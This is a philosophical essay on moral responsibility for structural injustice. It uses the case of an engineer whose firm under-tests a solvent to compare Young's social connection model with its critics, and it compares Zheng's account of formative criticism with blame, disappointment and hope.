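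Barry and Ferracioli think Young made the liability model look weaker than it is. Young assumed that a person is liable only if, without that person's actions, the harm would have been smaller or would not have happened. Lawyers widely reject that test. If two factories each dumped enough poison to kill the same fish, the test would excuse both. Barry and Ferracioli also distinguish being liable to blame from being liable to bear a burden. A shopper might owe garment workers some effort or money without deserving blame.

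These points narrow the gap between the models but don't remove Young's practical worry that people who feel accused look for someone else to accuse. Barry and Ferracioli reply that blaming Nike helped draw shoppers into the campaign against sweatshops. Both effects are possible, and we can't learn from philosophy which is more common.

### How much each person should take on

Young admitted that most of us take part in too many unjust processes to work on all of them. She later proposed four guides for deciding what to do, which McKeown (2022) explains in *Responsibility*. Power is a person's capacity to change the injustice, and privilege is how much she benefits from it. Interest is how much the injustice affects her or how much she cares about it. Collective ability is whether she belongs to a group that could do something about it. A student, for example, has little power over clothing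 factories but can press her university to buy Fair Trade clothes.

Suppose that one of the firm's customers owns a small workshop, where she and four employees will clean machine parts with the solvent.

| Guide | Mara | Her chief executive | The workshop owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Cannot move the launch, but can influence the safety leaflet and what managers read | Can postpone his own launch and propose a joint delay to the other two firms | Can ask for test results, improve ventilation or buy something else |
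| Privilege | A salary and perhaps a bonus | Probably the largest gain of the three, if his pay depends on sales | A cheaper or faster way to clean parts |
| Interest | Little danger to her own health, though she cares about the risk | Little to gain from a delay unless his rivals delay too | Her own lungs and those of her staff |
| Collective ability | 299 fellow engineers and perhaps a professional body | An industry association and direct access to the other chief executives | A trade association of workshops that could refuse to buy untested products |

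The chief executive has the most to do. Mara's best opportunity is to organise her colleagues, much as Hindriks would advise. The workshop owner has the strongest interest in longer tests, but she can't act on it because she doesn't know they weren't run. The four guides don't include knowledge, which Mara has and the workshop owner lacks. If Mara can lawfully tell the workshops' trade association what the tests left out, she may do more good than her modest power over the launch suggests.

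The guides give no method for weighing one consideration against another, or for deciding how many evenings Mara should give to the cause. Defenders of Young say that structural problems call for practical judgment and that nobody should expect a formula. That is reasonable, since doctors and parents manage without formulas too. But Mara still can't tell from the guides when she has done enough, which is the same difficulty she would have with an imperfect duty.

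### When the time for acting has passed

According to Young's model, the responsibility to help change a harmful system always concerns the future and doesn't imply fault. But suppose Mara stays in the industry for twenty years and, although she has this responsibility every year, does nothing to help change how firms test their products. Nussbaum objected that when the time for acting has passed, such a person "is guilty of not having shouldered her responsibility" (quoted in Guljar, 2026, *Reimagining Justice Beyond Blame*). If nobody may say so, people can ignore their responsibilities without being held to account.

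Barry and Ferracioli make a similar point. They find it odd to say that people have strong reasons to act now but acquire no extra responsibility if they fail to. They also think this view is unfair, because a country that wastes its money on weapons might become too poor to improve its factories, and more prudent countries would then have to pay a larger share. And if each year's failures add nothing to people's later responsibility, people have less incentive to act this year.

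Guljar offers three replies on Young's behalf:

- Asking people what they can do next motivates them better than guilt, which often makes them defensive. Nussbaum herself has argued that compassion and love can be powerful political motives.
- Public pressure can hold people to account whether or not they feel guilty, as campaigners showed when they exposed clothing companies.
- Unions and other organised groups can force unwilling people to change, so reform doesn't depend on everyone's conscience.

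The first reply rests on weak evidence. Guljar cites a book by the psychologists June Tangney and Ronda Dearing, but they are best known for distinguishing guilt from shame and arguing that guilt often leads people to make amends. The other two replies are better, but all three concern how to get people to act and don't address Nussbaum's claim about someone who has failed to act. If Mara had a responsibility for twenty years and ignored it without an excuse, it is hard to see why nobody may hold that against her.

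Young could have conceded this without giving up her model. Mara's original responsibility came from her position in the industry, not from any wrongdoing. She would later be to blame for never trying to change how firms test their products, but not for every injury the industry's solvents had caused. The lesser fault would also be easier to establish.

The concession also applies less often than Nussbaum's wording suggests. As with an imperfect duty, missing one campaign would not yet make Mara guilty. Young did distinguish blaming people from criticising them and holding them accountable. Criticism and accountability might cover these smaller failures, but she didn't explain how they differ from blame.

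### Changing the system from inside a role

Mara might still say that reforming the chemical industry isn't her job. Zheng (2018), in *What is My Role in Changing the System?*, thinks Young had too little to say in reply. On Zheng's alternative, the Role-Ideal Model, people are responsible for structural injustice through their social roles, such as parent, employee or citizen. A role is a set of expectations that comes with a person's relationships to others, and people maintain it by rewarding those who meet the expectations and penalising those who don't. A role-ideal is a person's own idea of how to perform a role well. For example, two teachers may both meet the basic expectations while one keeps a strict distance from students and the other jokes with them.

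Zheng argues that people make up a social structure by performing their roles. Young had said that they contribute to it causally, which is open to the objection that one person's contribution has no effect. Zheng considers that objection irrelevant. If an industry's careless testing consists of what its engineers, managers and buyers routinely do, then Mara carries out part of it every working day, whether or not her leaving would delay a launch.

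Mara can also perform her role differently, which Zheng calls pushing the boundaries of a role. When professors sign an open letter, for instance, a sympathetic dean can more easily resist pressure from other administrators. If Mara and a few colleagues always asked to see the full vapour report before approving a design, managers would begin to expect it. A manager who privately wanted longer tests could then tell the directors that the engineers insisted on them.

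If Mara says "it isn't my job", her friend can now reply that it is part of being a good engineer to ask whether her product will hurt people. The friend can remind her of that without proving that she deserves blame, just as a school can require a teacher to broaden her reading list whether or not she was at fault for the old one. Zheng later developed a fuller theory of criticism that aims at improvement. Her 2018 model also limits how much people must do, because they contribute to change mostly through work they are doing anyway. But they must contribute in all their roles, so Mara would still have to think about injustice outside the office.

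The model works less well when people disagree about what makes a good engineer or executive. The chief executive may sincerely believe that a good executive beats his rivals to market. Zheng accepts that her theory can't settle such disputes and says that arguing about them is part of politics. This is fair, but it means that reminding someone of his role works best when he already partly agrees. She also doesn't fully answer the inefficacy argument. Mara may be part of an unjust practice and still reasonably ask how much of her life she should spend on changing a very small part of it.

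### People with the power to stop it

McKeown thinks Young left out the responsibility of powerful agents. Governments and multinational companies can often change an unjust structure but fail to, and some work to preserve it. Clothing companies, for example, lobby for lax regulation because they profit from bad working conditions. Saying only that these companies share responsibility with shoppers and garment workers is too lenient.

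In later work she divides structural injustice into three kinds. It is pure if nobody foresaw it and nobody can remedy it. It is avoidable if the results are foreseeable and someone could remedy them but doesn't. It is deliberate if powerful agents keep it going because they benefit. She doubts that many pure cases exist. Even Sandy's trouble looks avoidable to her, since governments could pay for tenants' lawyers or help with the rent. She holds the powerful agents morally responsible in avoidable and deliberate cases, and they may deserve blame.

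If Mara's chief executive could arrange a joint delay and never tries, the danger to the workers is avoidable. If he lobbies against a law that would require longer tests, it begins to look deliberate. Vittorio Bufacchi complains that McKeown's idea of deliberate injustice depends heavily on intention, which she doesn't analyse closely enough. The chief executive probably doesn't want anyone's lungs to suffer, but he wants to save money and knows that other people may suffer as a result. If that counts as deliberate, so will many avoidable injustices, but if it doesn't, few executives will ever fit the description. To blame him, though, it may be enough that he knew of the danger, could have reduced it and worked to prevent others from reducing it.

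Powerful people may also prefer not to know. In *Responsibility and ignorance*, Hayward argues that Young relied too much on changing how privileged people understand their responsibilities. Writing about racial injustice, Hayward describes privileged people's ignorance as motivated and thinks disruptive politics is needed to interrupt it. A chief executive who has avoided reading the vapour report for a year is unlikely to read it because someone shows him four guides, but he might read it if his engineers stopped work.

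### Sanctions without desert

Guljar's main concern is how to hold people to account for structural injustice at all. He describes a "punishment dilemma" made up of three claims that he thinks we can't maintain together:

1. Punishment based on what people deserve doesn't fit structural injustice, because it requires an identifiable person who voluntarily did wrong and directly caused the harm.
2. It is intolerable to hold nobody accountable, partly because victims often want accountability as recognition of what they have suffered.
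3. The legal institutions that would hold people accountable help to produce the injustice.

He illustrates the third claim with the legal scholar Virginia Mantouvalou's account of Marcell, a British agency worker. Employment law and the conditions on welfare benefits together keep Marcell in insecure work, though no employer breaks the law. Courts that apply those laws are poorly placed to protect him from them.

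The three claims could all be true together. They create a dilemma only if we must choose between deserved punishment and no accountability. Guljar proposes a third option, which he calls transformative sanction, a coercive measure meant mainly to disrupt an unjust structure. In 2013, for example, a federal court found that the New York police had violated people's constitutional rights by stopping and searching them. The court ordered the department to change its training and supervision and appointed an independent monitor, but it didn't jail the officers.

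Other sanctions on his list include barring people from powerful posts, making those who benefit pay for reforms, and holding public inquiries. He turns Young's guides into four questions and says a sanction is warranted only if the answer to each is yes. Can this agent change the process? Would impunity protect an advantage the agent hasn't earned? Do the affected people want the sanction? Would it help them to organise?

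In the solvent case, a court could order all three firms to complete a ninety-day inhalation study, publish the results and pay for lung checks for workers already exposed. It might also remove the chief executive. Mara would not be penalised, because she has too little power over the process. This is a strength of the proposal, since organisations in trouble often scapegoat junior staff.

The question about what affected people want is less helpful here. Guljar looks for communities that have organised and made demands, but the workers who will use the solvent don't yet know they are at risk. If a court had to wait for them to organise, some of them might be ill before it could act.

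It is also hard to justify removing someone from his post if he has done nothing to deserve it. Guljar's example of a polluting company avoids this difficulty by removing executives who "knowingly maintained harmful practices". But the liability model already covers such people, because they are at fault. The New York court had likewise found that the police broke the law. Courts would still impose these sanctions, so the third claim remains a problem. Guljar proposes public explanations, appeals, regular reviews and a veto for affected communities. These would reduce the danger of abuse, but they would not make the courts independent of the system they are meant to change.

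The proposal is more convincing for orders that change how firms operate than for penalties on individuals. A firm that has to test its solvent loses some time and money, but nobody has to show that it deserves the loss. If the order binds all three firms, their managers can no longer say that a rival would gain by skipping the test.

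## Criticism that aims at improvement instead of judgment

A court could order all three firms to test the solvent properly, but Mara's friend can only talk to her. If the friend accuses her of doing wrong, Mara can reply that she broke no rule, that somebody else would do the same work, or that refusing would ruin her. On Zheng's theory of moral criticism, the friend can instead criticise Mara for falling short of an ideal without establishing that she deserves blame, much as a teacher can comment on an essay without giving it a mark.

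### Examiners and instructors

Zheng explains two terms from educational theory by comparing a driving examiner with a driving instructor. The examiner's assessment is summative because it measures the learner against a standard to decide whether she gets a licence. The instructor may see the same mistakes, but his assessment is formative because he points them out to help her improve.

The philosopher Michael Scriven introduced the terms in 1967, in writing about how to evaluate school curricula. Benjamin Bloom and two colleagues applied them to students' learning in 1971. Taras (2012), in *Assessing Assessment Theories*, argues that the terms changed meaning, from two processes of assessment in Scriven's work to two uses of the results in Bloom's. Zheng's version is closer to Bloom's, since it depends on what a criticism is for.

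Students often fail to improve even when teachers give them regular, accurate judgments of their work. Sadler (1989), in *Formative assessment and the design of instructional systems*, sought to explain this and concluded that, to improve, a student must at the same time know what good work looks like, be able to compare her own work with it, and have some way of closing the gap. A grade alone does little to help with any of these.

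Under the strict definition of feedback that Sadler adopted, information about a gap counts as feedback only if someone uses it to change the gap. Otherwise it is "dangling data". The tester's warning at Mara's firm is an example, since it never reached anyone who could delay the launch.

The two kinds of assessment can also interfere with each other. Students who get a grade and comments together may focus on the grade and learn nothing from the comments. Zheng thinks blame has a similar effect, because someone who feels accused may stop listening.

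### Two kinds of licence

According to Zheng, most philosophers model moral criticism on legal punishment. In what she calls the juridical model, when someone violates a moral standard, other people may impose a sanction, such as anger or keeping their distance, provided that the person acted wrongly and was fully responsible. Scanlon and several others would deny that blame is a punishment, but Zheng thinks they justify it in the same way, by connecting wrongness and responsibility with blameworthiness.

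In formative criticism, people may tell someone who falls short of an ideal about that ideal, and perhaps offer a suggestion. Unlike criticism meant as judgment, this doesn't require anyone to show that she broke a rule or give anyone a right to penalise her.

The tone of a remark doesn't show whether it aims at improvement or judgment. A driving instructor who shouts "Brake!" is trying to improve the learner's driving, while an examiner who says "I'm so sorry" is telling the learner that they failed.

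Zheng links the two kinds of criticism to two ways in which people experience morality. Sometimes they experience it as a set of commands, such as not to lie or cheat, which they either obey or disobey on each occasion. At other times they experience it as an ideal that they are drawn towards but can never fully achieve. An ideal professor, for example, might tutor every student individually, redesign her course for each new class and accept every invitation to serve on a committee. No actual professor could do all of that, but she may still have reason to do more of it than she does.

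Philosophers often say that "ought" implies "can", but Zheng proposes that for ideals, "ought" implies only "can strive towards". A person then never reaches a point of having done enough, so a critic can't easily show that they have violated a standard. Imperfect duties don't solve this problem if they set only a minimum, because someone who has done the minimum can still do more. Marcia Baron made a similar complaint about people who treat morality as a chore to get out of the way, like mowing the lawn.

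The line between commands and ideals isn't sharp. Zheng notes that for a person with no livelihood, even avoiding theft may be an ideal to strive for. But most of us can tell the difference between a colleague who steals from the charity box and one who could have given more.

### How accurate a critic has to be

An examiner's mistake can put a dangerous driver on the road or make a good driver lose her job. Examiners' assessments therefore need to be valid, meaning they measure what they are supposed to measure, and reliable, meaning equally good drivers get the same result from different examiners. An instructor can be less exact. If he tells a learner that she brakes two seconds late when it is really one, she should still brake earlier.

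Zheng applies this to morality. We need to be confident that we have judged someone fairly before we penalise her, but to give her feedback we need to be right only about the direction she should move in, and we hardly need to know how she compares with anyone else. Sadler also gave reliability a lower priority in feedback, but he still wanted teachers to concentrate on judging each piece of work correctly.

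Zheng's weaker requirement is reasonable where the other person can easily correct the mistake. Suppose Mara's friend thinks the rats breathed the vapour for one week, when it was two. Mara can correct her, and the friend's suggestion that Mara press for longer tests will be just as good. But if the firm had already run a ninety-day study that the friend hadn't heard of, her suggestion would be useless and rather insulting.

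### Three people who fall short

Zheng describes three cases in which formative criticism might be suitable. In the first, a person has probably done less than an imperfect duty requires. She may deserve blame, but she can reply that nobody in particular had a right to her help, and complain about do-gooders who interfere in other people's lives. Hanna Pickard and Andrea Westlund recommend judging such a person blameworthy without the angry, punishing attitude that makes blame sting. Zheng thinks the critic doesn't need to consider blameworthiness. The critic needs to know only that the person could aspire to do better, and can ask a question that invokes the ideal, such as whether the person wants everyone to have clean water.

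The second person does her duty but narrowly misses a chance to do more. Nobody can blame her for that, but a critic might still express disappointment, say she hopes to see the person next time, or mention someone who did go further. Zheng's example is Greta Thunberg, who was fifteen when she began her weekly protests alone.

The third is already doing as much as any human could. Zheng thinks there is room for criticism even here, though it can't be meant to make the person do more. She compares it to showing a rock climber how she would have to move to reach the top, even if she isn't physically able to do it. By Sadler's definition this would be dangling data, because nobody can use it to close the gap. Zheng replies that besides guiding action, criticism can affect what people notice and care about, and stop them from becoming complacent or giving up.

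Zheng finds some support for this in how very good people turn down requests. "I've already done enough" sounds wrong even from someone who has. "I'm sorry, but I just can't take on anything more" sounds better, because the speaker accepts that the problem still matters. Zheng thinks a speaker who accepts this needs no further criticism.

This argument relies on the philosopher Elise Springer, whose 2013 book *Communicating Moral Concern* treats criticism as a way of drawing another person's attention to a problem. According to Drake (2013), in *Springer Authors Book on Communicating Moral Concern*, Springer steers critics away from the familiar aims of justifying and expressing feelings such as resentment, or controlling what somebody does. A critic who communicates concern hopes the other person will take it up, but she doesn't try to dictate what happens next. A raised eyebrow or a well-timed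 question may be enough.

Zheng's longest example of this comes from August Wilson's play *Fences*. Bono knows that his best friend, Troy, is cheating on his wife, Rose. He tells Troy that Rose is a good woman who loves him. Troy asks why he is bringing this up and protests, "You saying I don't measure up." Bono won't agree that he is saying that, and answers that he knows what Rose means to Troy and doesn't want to see him mess up. Troy says he appreciates it and would say the same to Bono.

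Bono never shows anger, threatens the friendship, suggests that Troy wishes Rose harm or asks for a promise. Zheng thinks Bono is satisfied once Troy stops defending himself and admits that cheating on one's wife is a problem. Bono could have blamed Troy for deceiving Rose and breaking his promises to her, so the scene shows that a critic may choose feedback even when blame would be justified.

### The professor on leave

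Zheng developed the theory mainly to deal with what she calls structural wrongs, which are otherwise unobjectionable acts that harm others by forming part of an unjust social process. Buying food harvested by exploited workers is a structural wrong, because a fairer society could produce the same food without exploiting anyone. Eating living things is not a structural wrong, because people would have to do that in any society.

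Blame is often hard to justify in such cases. A shopper may lack the time and money to track down ethically produced goods, and nobody can trace a particular worker's injury to her purchase. Zheng compares the critic to a court, which must not convict without enough evidence even if the accused is guilty. She concludes that it is mainly the system that deserves a sanction, and that the sanction should be reform. Since the system consists of people, the work of reforming it falls on them, as Young also thought. No one can complete that work alone, so it is an ideal for each of them.

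Mara only partly fits this description. There is nothing wrong with engineering in itself, and her part in any injury would be hard to trace. But Zheng mostly means people who neither know about the harm nor want it, and Mara knows exactly what the tests left out, so she is easier to blame than a shopper who has never heard of conditions on the farm.

Some people couldn't leave an unjust system without giving up most of what they live for, because the activities that give their lives meaning depend on unjust institutions. Wallace calls this the "bourgeois predicament". Some universities, for example, were founded with profits from the slave trade and still help to preserve class differences. Zheng's example is a professor at an elite university. Her seminars help middle-class students get well-paid jobs, and she can take research leave because the university has plenty of insecurely employed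 lecturers who need the money and will teach her courses at short notice.

If this professor alienates students from disadvantaged backgrounds and takes no interest in the adjuncts, Zheng thinks a critic may express disappointment or ask her to account for herself. Even if she behaves impeccably towards all of them, a colleague may still ask, "Did you hear about the adjuncts' rally yesterday?" It would be unreasonable to expect her to resign, and her resignation wouldn't improve the adjuncts' contracts. But she could support their campaign. She could also raise the subject herself by admitting that she regrets what her leave depends on.

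The question about the rally may not be a criticism at all. If it is appropriate to ask it of someone whose conduct is faultless, it seems more like passing on news. Springer's view supports calling it a criticism, because she thinks a critic is mainly trying to direct someone's attention to a problem, and the colleague is doing that. But this view makes criticism very broad, and a professor who heard the question as a friendly invitation wouldn't have misunderstood it.

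### Two versions of a criticism of Mara

Suppose Mara has written the safety leaflet. It says truthfully that the firm tested the vapour, but not that the test lasted only two weeks and used only rats. Her friend could make a summative criticism: "You were wrong to write this. You knew what the test left out, and I can't trust you as I did." Or she could make a formative one: "The people who use this should be able to find out what the test left out, and the leaflet doesn't tell them. Could you and the tester add a sentence?"

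| Version | What the friend asserts | Evidence she needs |
|---|---|---|
| Summative | Mara had a duty to mention the gap in the tests | A law, professional rule or moral argument that applies to whoever writes the leaflet |
| Summative | She broke the duty knowingly, and could have kept it | What Mara had read, and what her managers would have let her write |
| Summative | She had no adequate justification or excuse | What refusing would have cost her, and whether her replacement would have written something worse |
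| Summative | The friend is entitled to trust her less | Enough confidence in the three claims above to justify a penalty |
| Formative | A good leaflet would tell users what the tests left out | A reason why users would want to know, such as the need for better ventilation |
| Formative | This leaflet doesn't tell them | The leaflet and the tester's report |
| Formative | Mara may be able to improve it | A rough idea of what she can change, which she is free to correct |

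The formative version avoids most of the questions that make Mara hard to blame. The friend doesn't need to know how many injuries the extra sentence would prevent, or how much Mara may sacrifice for strangers. What Mara did might be justified if someone else would have written the leaflet, but that wouldn't make the leaflet any better.

Mara could still disagree about the ideal. She might say that workers don't read long leaflets, so a good one should contain only the most important instructions. The friend would then have to argue about what makes a good leaflet. The friend could lose that argument, but it would be more useful than arguing about whether Mara is a bad person.

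The formative version can also leave out the most important point. If Mara had written that the firm had fully tested the vapour, she would have lied about a danger to people's health. Her friend would be understating this by saying only that the leaflet could be more informative, because that treats the lie as a gap between the leaflet and an ideal.

### The judgment inside the feedback

Taras argues that feedback always requires a judgment, because someone has to compare a piece of work with a standard, openly or not, before she can comment on it. If Taras is right, Mara's friend must have judged the leaflet before suggesting a change to it. Taras had already complained in *Summative and formative assessment* (2008) that Sadler's theory doesn't examine how formative and summative assessment are related.

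Zheng concedes in a footnote that pointing out a gap implies some evaluation, but replies that people can use the same information for different purposes. The concession barely weakens her theory as long as the judgment concerns only the leaflet. The friend can see that a sentence is missing without having a view about whether Mara deserves blame for leaving it out.

It is harder to believe that Bono has no view about Troy. Zheng allows that Bono may have privately condemned Troy, but she says we needn't read the scene this way. Bono may feel that he doesn't know all the details, or he may be unable to reconcile a harsh judgment with his faith in Troy's decency. These readings are possible, but Troy immediately takes Bono to be judging him, even though Bono has spoken only about Rose.

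In *Can We Talk?*, Anderson (2022) distinguishes first-order moral claims, which call on people to prevent harm or correct an injustice, from second-order claims about who is a good or bad person. Listeners often mistake the first kind for the second. During the Covid-19 pandemic, for example, some Americans took other people's masks as an insult to those who didn't wear them, and the argument shifted from the disease to who was a hypocrite.

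The mistake is especially tempting when the listener is part of the problem. Anderson notes that we can ask people to help after an earthquake without implying that anyone is to blame, but it is hard to point out that someone's behaviour is spreading a disease without seeming to blame him. Mara's case is like the second, since she wrote the leaflet. Anderson advises describing precisely what is harmful and avoiding words that people hear as condemnation. Mara's friend would do better to talk about the missing sentence than to call the leaflet shameful, though Mara may feel accused anyway.

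Taras also objects that nobody can control what other people will later do with an assessment, and Zheng does not answer this. A teacher's informal impressions of a pupil may end up in a report that parents, the head and next year's teacher read. Taras considers such records more dangerous than examination results, because nobody checks whether they are accurate.

The same could happen to Mara. Suppose a colleague emails her a friendly note about the leaflet, and a year later a manager looking for someone to dismiss finds it. The colleague only wanted to help and wrote the note without the care an accusation requires, but it is now evidence against Mara. Zheng's relaxed attitude to accuracy suits a conversation over dinner, but someone who criticises Mara in writing or in front of her employer should check the facts nearly as carefully as if they were accusing her.

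### Talking down to people

A driving instructor is an awkward model for a moral critic, because the instructor knows how to drive and the learner doesn't. Mara's friend has no special expertise in morality and knows far less about solvents than Mara does. If the friend sets out to improve her, Mara may reasonably ask what entitles the friend to do so.

In response to this objection, Zheng admits that nobody can be an accredited instructor of morality. She therefore offers a second comparison, with scholars who read one another's drafts in a workshop. They give useful comments even when they disagree about what makes a good paper, and commenting is a different job from deciding whether a journal should publish the paper. On this model, the critic points out a problem and starts a conversation about it, from which she may also learn.

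Anderson adds that critics don't claim to be better than other people just by asking them to help solve a problem. If only morally superior people were entitled to ask, nobody would be, and everyone could ignore everyone else's concerns. She calls communicating concern "a call to attention" and thinks critics should be ready to hear that they have misunderstood the problem or its solution.

Kindly feedback can be condescending in a way that anger is not. A critic who ignores every question of fault and asks only how to make Mara behave better comes close to Strawson's objective attitude, and Mara might prefer to be argued with. Springer's view partly avoids this danger, because a critic who follows it doesn't try to control the result but wants Mara to look at the problem and respond to it.

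Some of Zheng's sample remarks wouldn't pass this test. An adult who is asked whether she wants everyone to have clean water can give only one answer, so the question isn't a real one. Many people would be more irritated to hear how young Greta Thunberg was than to be told plainly that they should have come to the march. The friend's question about the leaflet is better because Mara may know something the friend doesn't, such as that the company's lawyers had already deleted the sentence.

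Withholding criticism can be disrespectful too. *Critical Injustice*, an article in the *American Philosophical Quarterly*, examines cases in which prejudice leads people to criticise someone too little. A manager who assumes that an older engineer can't learn might praise her reports and never mention the errors in them. This supports Zheng's claim that people deserve feedback when they fall short, because when we give it, we treat them as capable of doing better.

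### When the criticism would stop

Everybody falls short of an ideal all the time, so on Zheng's theory everybody is always open to criticism. Zheng accepts this, writing that formative responses are in principle always justifiable, and compares them to friendly reminders that we might send even to people who are doing just as they should. Even if Mara added the sentence, helped the tester and organised her colleagues, her friend could still bring up the people who work with the firm's older products.

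Zheng doesn't directly answer the complaint that such criticism would be endless. Her closest reply is that criticism is unnecessary once the other person has taken up the concern. That rule is sensible for one conversation. If Mara says that she cares about the workers but has no energy left this month, her friend should drop the subject. But the workers will be in the same danger next month, and Zheng doesn't say when the friend may raise it again. She does note that some occasions, such as times of mourning, may be wrong for any criticism. She can therefore distinguish warranted criticism from wise criticism, though she leaves it mostly to the critic to work out what is wise.

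Sadler's work on teaching is more practical on this point. If a teacher raises her expectations faster than a student improves, the student may feel she is getting nowhere even while her work is getting better, and eventually stop trying. Sadler suggests giving students a range of standards to aim for instead of only the highest, and perhaps negotiating the target with each student. Mara's friend could likewise suggest one sentence for one leaflet and be pleased when Mara writes it. If she compares every improvement with a perfectly just chemical industry, Mara will stop telling her things.

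Because there are endless gaps to point out, a critic's choice of which ones to mention also matters. Suppose a manager sends friendly safety reminders only to engineers who belong to a union. Each reminder may be accurate and polite, and each engineer may learn something from it. We can see he is being unfair only by comparing the engineers who get reminders with those who don't. Consistency between people was the main thing feedback was not supposed to need, and Zheng doesn't discuss what happens when critics use that freedom to pick on someone.

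### Whether gentle criticism is enough

Bono's tact does Rose little good. Troy carries on with the affair, which causes her terrible pain. One scene in a play can't prove that gentle criticism fails, but it illustrates the obvious worry that it is easy to thank a critic who demands nothing and then ignore the criticism.

Zheng largely sets this objection aside, since she isn't trying to establish which kind of criticism works best. She accepts that blaming and shaming may mobilise people effectively, and that they can be fully justified against identifiable people who do something egregious, or against an unjust system as a whole. But she warns that effective condemnation can go beyond what people deserve. Campaigners who denounce an entire class of people will also condemn some who are doing their best to live decently.

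Cheshire Calhoun argued in 1989 that we sometimes have reason to reproach people who don't deserve it. In an oppressive society, many people do wrong without realising it because everyone around them does the same, and reproach may be how they learn. The purpose of reproach then conflicts with its justification. Zheng is more optimistic because formative criticism is always justified in principle and aims only at improvement. This removes the conflict only if formative criticism does improve people, which is a question for psychologists.

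Zheng also describes cases where feedback probably wouldn't be enough. People learn to see the police as defenders of public safety, so they may not recognise police brutality as brutality. Protesters who call officers killers can force people to reconsider. She thinks such a radical change in how people see a practice is unlikely without harsh criticism.

Something similar may be true of an industry that regards two weeks of tests on rats as normal. A campaigner who accuses the three firms of experimenting on workers without their consent challenges that custom directly, while a friend who suggests another sentence for the leaflet doesn't. The accusation might be unfair to Mara, who tried to get the sentence in, but it might also make other engineers notice that something is wrong with the tests.

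## Disappointment, hope and asking for reasons

Even if Mara's friend isn't angry about the leaflet, she could be disappointed in Mara, hope that she will do better next time, or just want to know why the leaflet doesn't mention how short the tests were. On Zheng's theory, the friend's criticism should aim at improvement, but that leaves open how she may feel towards Mara while making it. Her feelings matter because Mara will probably notice them, and may mind them more than anything her friend says.

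### Anger for wrongs, disappointment for lesser failings

Schönherr thinks that anger and disappointment suit different kinds of failing. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Wrong acts differ in kind, not just in degree, from acts that are bad but permissible.
2. If two sorts of conduct differ in kind, the fitting responses to them should also differ in kind.
3. Anger fits only wrong acts.
4. Disappointment can fit acts that are bad but permissible.
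5. So someone who does something bad but permissible may deserve disappointment, but never anger.

He defines moral anger as a hot, negative emotion towards a person, which typically makes us want to retaliate. When it is fitting, it includes a judgment that the person acted wrongly. Moral disappointment is a cool emotion that inclines us to withdraw. It also includes a moral evaluation, but this may be only that the person did something bad.

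The definitions explain his verdict on Jonas, the gardener who planted cauliflower when he could have helped popularise yuca. Jonas knew the moral reasons for planting yuca, so his friends could reasonably be disappointed in him, but it would be absurd for them to want to get back at him for planting cauliflower.

The second premise is the weakest. Passing an exam differs in kind from failing it, but a teacher may be only slightly happier with a mark of 50 than with a 49. Schönherr can reply that the line between wrong and permissible acts matters more than a pass mark, because people who act permissibly shouldn't have to fear punishment. That is a good reason not to punish Jonas, but it doesn't rule out slight irritation with him, which is hardly a punishment.

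The third premise relies on the idea that angry people want to hurt someone, whereas disappointed people don't. But disappointed people can also cause pain. In Schönherr's example, a dog called Lessie chews up a remote control. In one version, her owner, Meredith, is angry and ignores Lessie all afternoon because she knows this will upset her. In another, Lessie has just come back from three months of training, and Meredith ignores her because she has given up. Lessie suffers either way, but Schönherr thinks Meredith retaliates only in the first version, where she means to hurt Lessie. The difference is real, but people often can't tell which they are doing. If Mara's friend stops ringing her, Mara may not know whether the friend is punishing her or has given up, and the friend may not know either.

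### The schoolmaster who did as everyone did

Fricker (2010), in *The Relativism of Blame and Williams' Relativism of Distance*, had already recommended disappointment for a different purpose, as a response to people who did serious harm while following the ordinary morality of their time. Her example is a schoolmaster, a few decades ago, who regularly caned boys. He took no pleasure in it and wasn't deceiving himself when he believed, like most people then, that it was good discipline. Fricker thinks his caning was morally bad but that we shouldn't blame him, because his place in history kept him from seeing what was wrong with it.

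She then imagines him a few years later, when critics are calling the practice brutal and their view is spreading, but he complacently keeps thinking as he always has. Fricker still wouldn't blame him, because the new view isn't yet part of ordinary moral thinking. But he could have taken it up, and we may be disappointed in him for his lack of imagination. Fricker calls this moral-epistemic disappointment. He might even feel it towards himself after he retires.

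If he had seen that caning was brutal and carried on anyway, he would be blameworthy. We might not blame him much, because he could lose his job by refusing and nobody had taught him another way to keep order.

Schönherr asks why we shouldn't blame a schoolmaster less if he is only partly aware of the brutality. But the man who disappoints Fricker has missed an idea that people around him were beginning to accept, and isn't even partly aware of the brutality. Schönherr could still point out that ideas become available gradually, and ask why blame shouldn't increase gradually too. Fricker accepts that the boundaries are vague. She asks whether it would be enough for one boy to protest that the master had no right to beat him, and doubts that any rule could settle this.

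Fricker excuses only ignorance that comes from a person's culture or period. On her view, a teacher today who thinks caning is normal because he was beaten as a boy would still be blameworthy, though perhaps less so. She leaves open whether a teenager who grows up surrounded by gangs has a cultural excuse. The same question arises about an engineer who has spent her whole career at firms that test solvents on rats for two weeks.

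If toxicologists have begun to criticise that custom, we might be disappointed in an engineer who has never thought about it. But Mara has thought about it, so she is more like the schoolmaster who sees that caning is brutal and carries on. On Fricker's view, she can't use the custom as an excuse, though she might deserve very little blame because of the threat to her job. She could still argue that her own work isn't wrong, and Fricker's account doesn't settle whether it is.

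### Expecting and hoping

In a reply to Fricker, also from 2010, Michael Brady questions what the disappointment is based on. We can't say that the schoolmaster failed to do what we predicted, because he behaved as people of his time usually did. He may instead have violated a normative expectation, a standard we may hold someone to whether or not we think they will meet it. But in a passage that Schönherr quotes, Brady finds it "very difficult to see" how someone could fail to meet such a standard without being open to blame.

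Schönherr answers that we can hold people to standards that go beyond their duties. Jonas's neighbours may expect him to act on a good moral reason when doing so would be easy, even though he isn't obliged to. This reply works for Jonas but not for Fricker's schoolmaster, since refraining from hitting children hardly goes beyond one's duty. Even for Jonas, "expect" seems a little strong, because it suggests that he owes his neighbours yuca. They would more naturally say that they had hoped he would grow it.

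Adrienne Martin introduced the term "normative hope" in her 2014 book *How We Hope*. In *Condemnatory Disappointment*, Telech and Dahan Katz explain it by distinguishing hope that something will happen from hope in a person. Someone who hoped to garden in the sun may be disappointed that it is raining, but not disappointed in anybody. To have normative hope in someone is to hold her up to a standard or ideal without demanding that she meet it.

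In 2020 Martin revised her account and described investing hope in a person as hoping to extend your own agency through that person's. Her main example is a father who gives his child money, teaches her, and tries to shape her values so that she will see the point of the opportunities he creates. Telech and Dahan Katz think this account fits parents and mentors better than other people. It might still fit Mara's friend, who wants the workers to be safe but can't change the leaflet herself. But Mara might not like the idea that her friend was pursuing her own aims through Mara.

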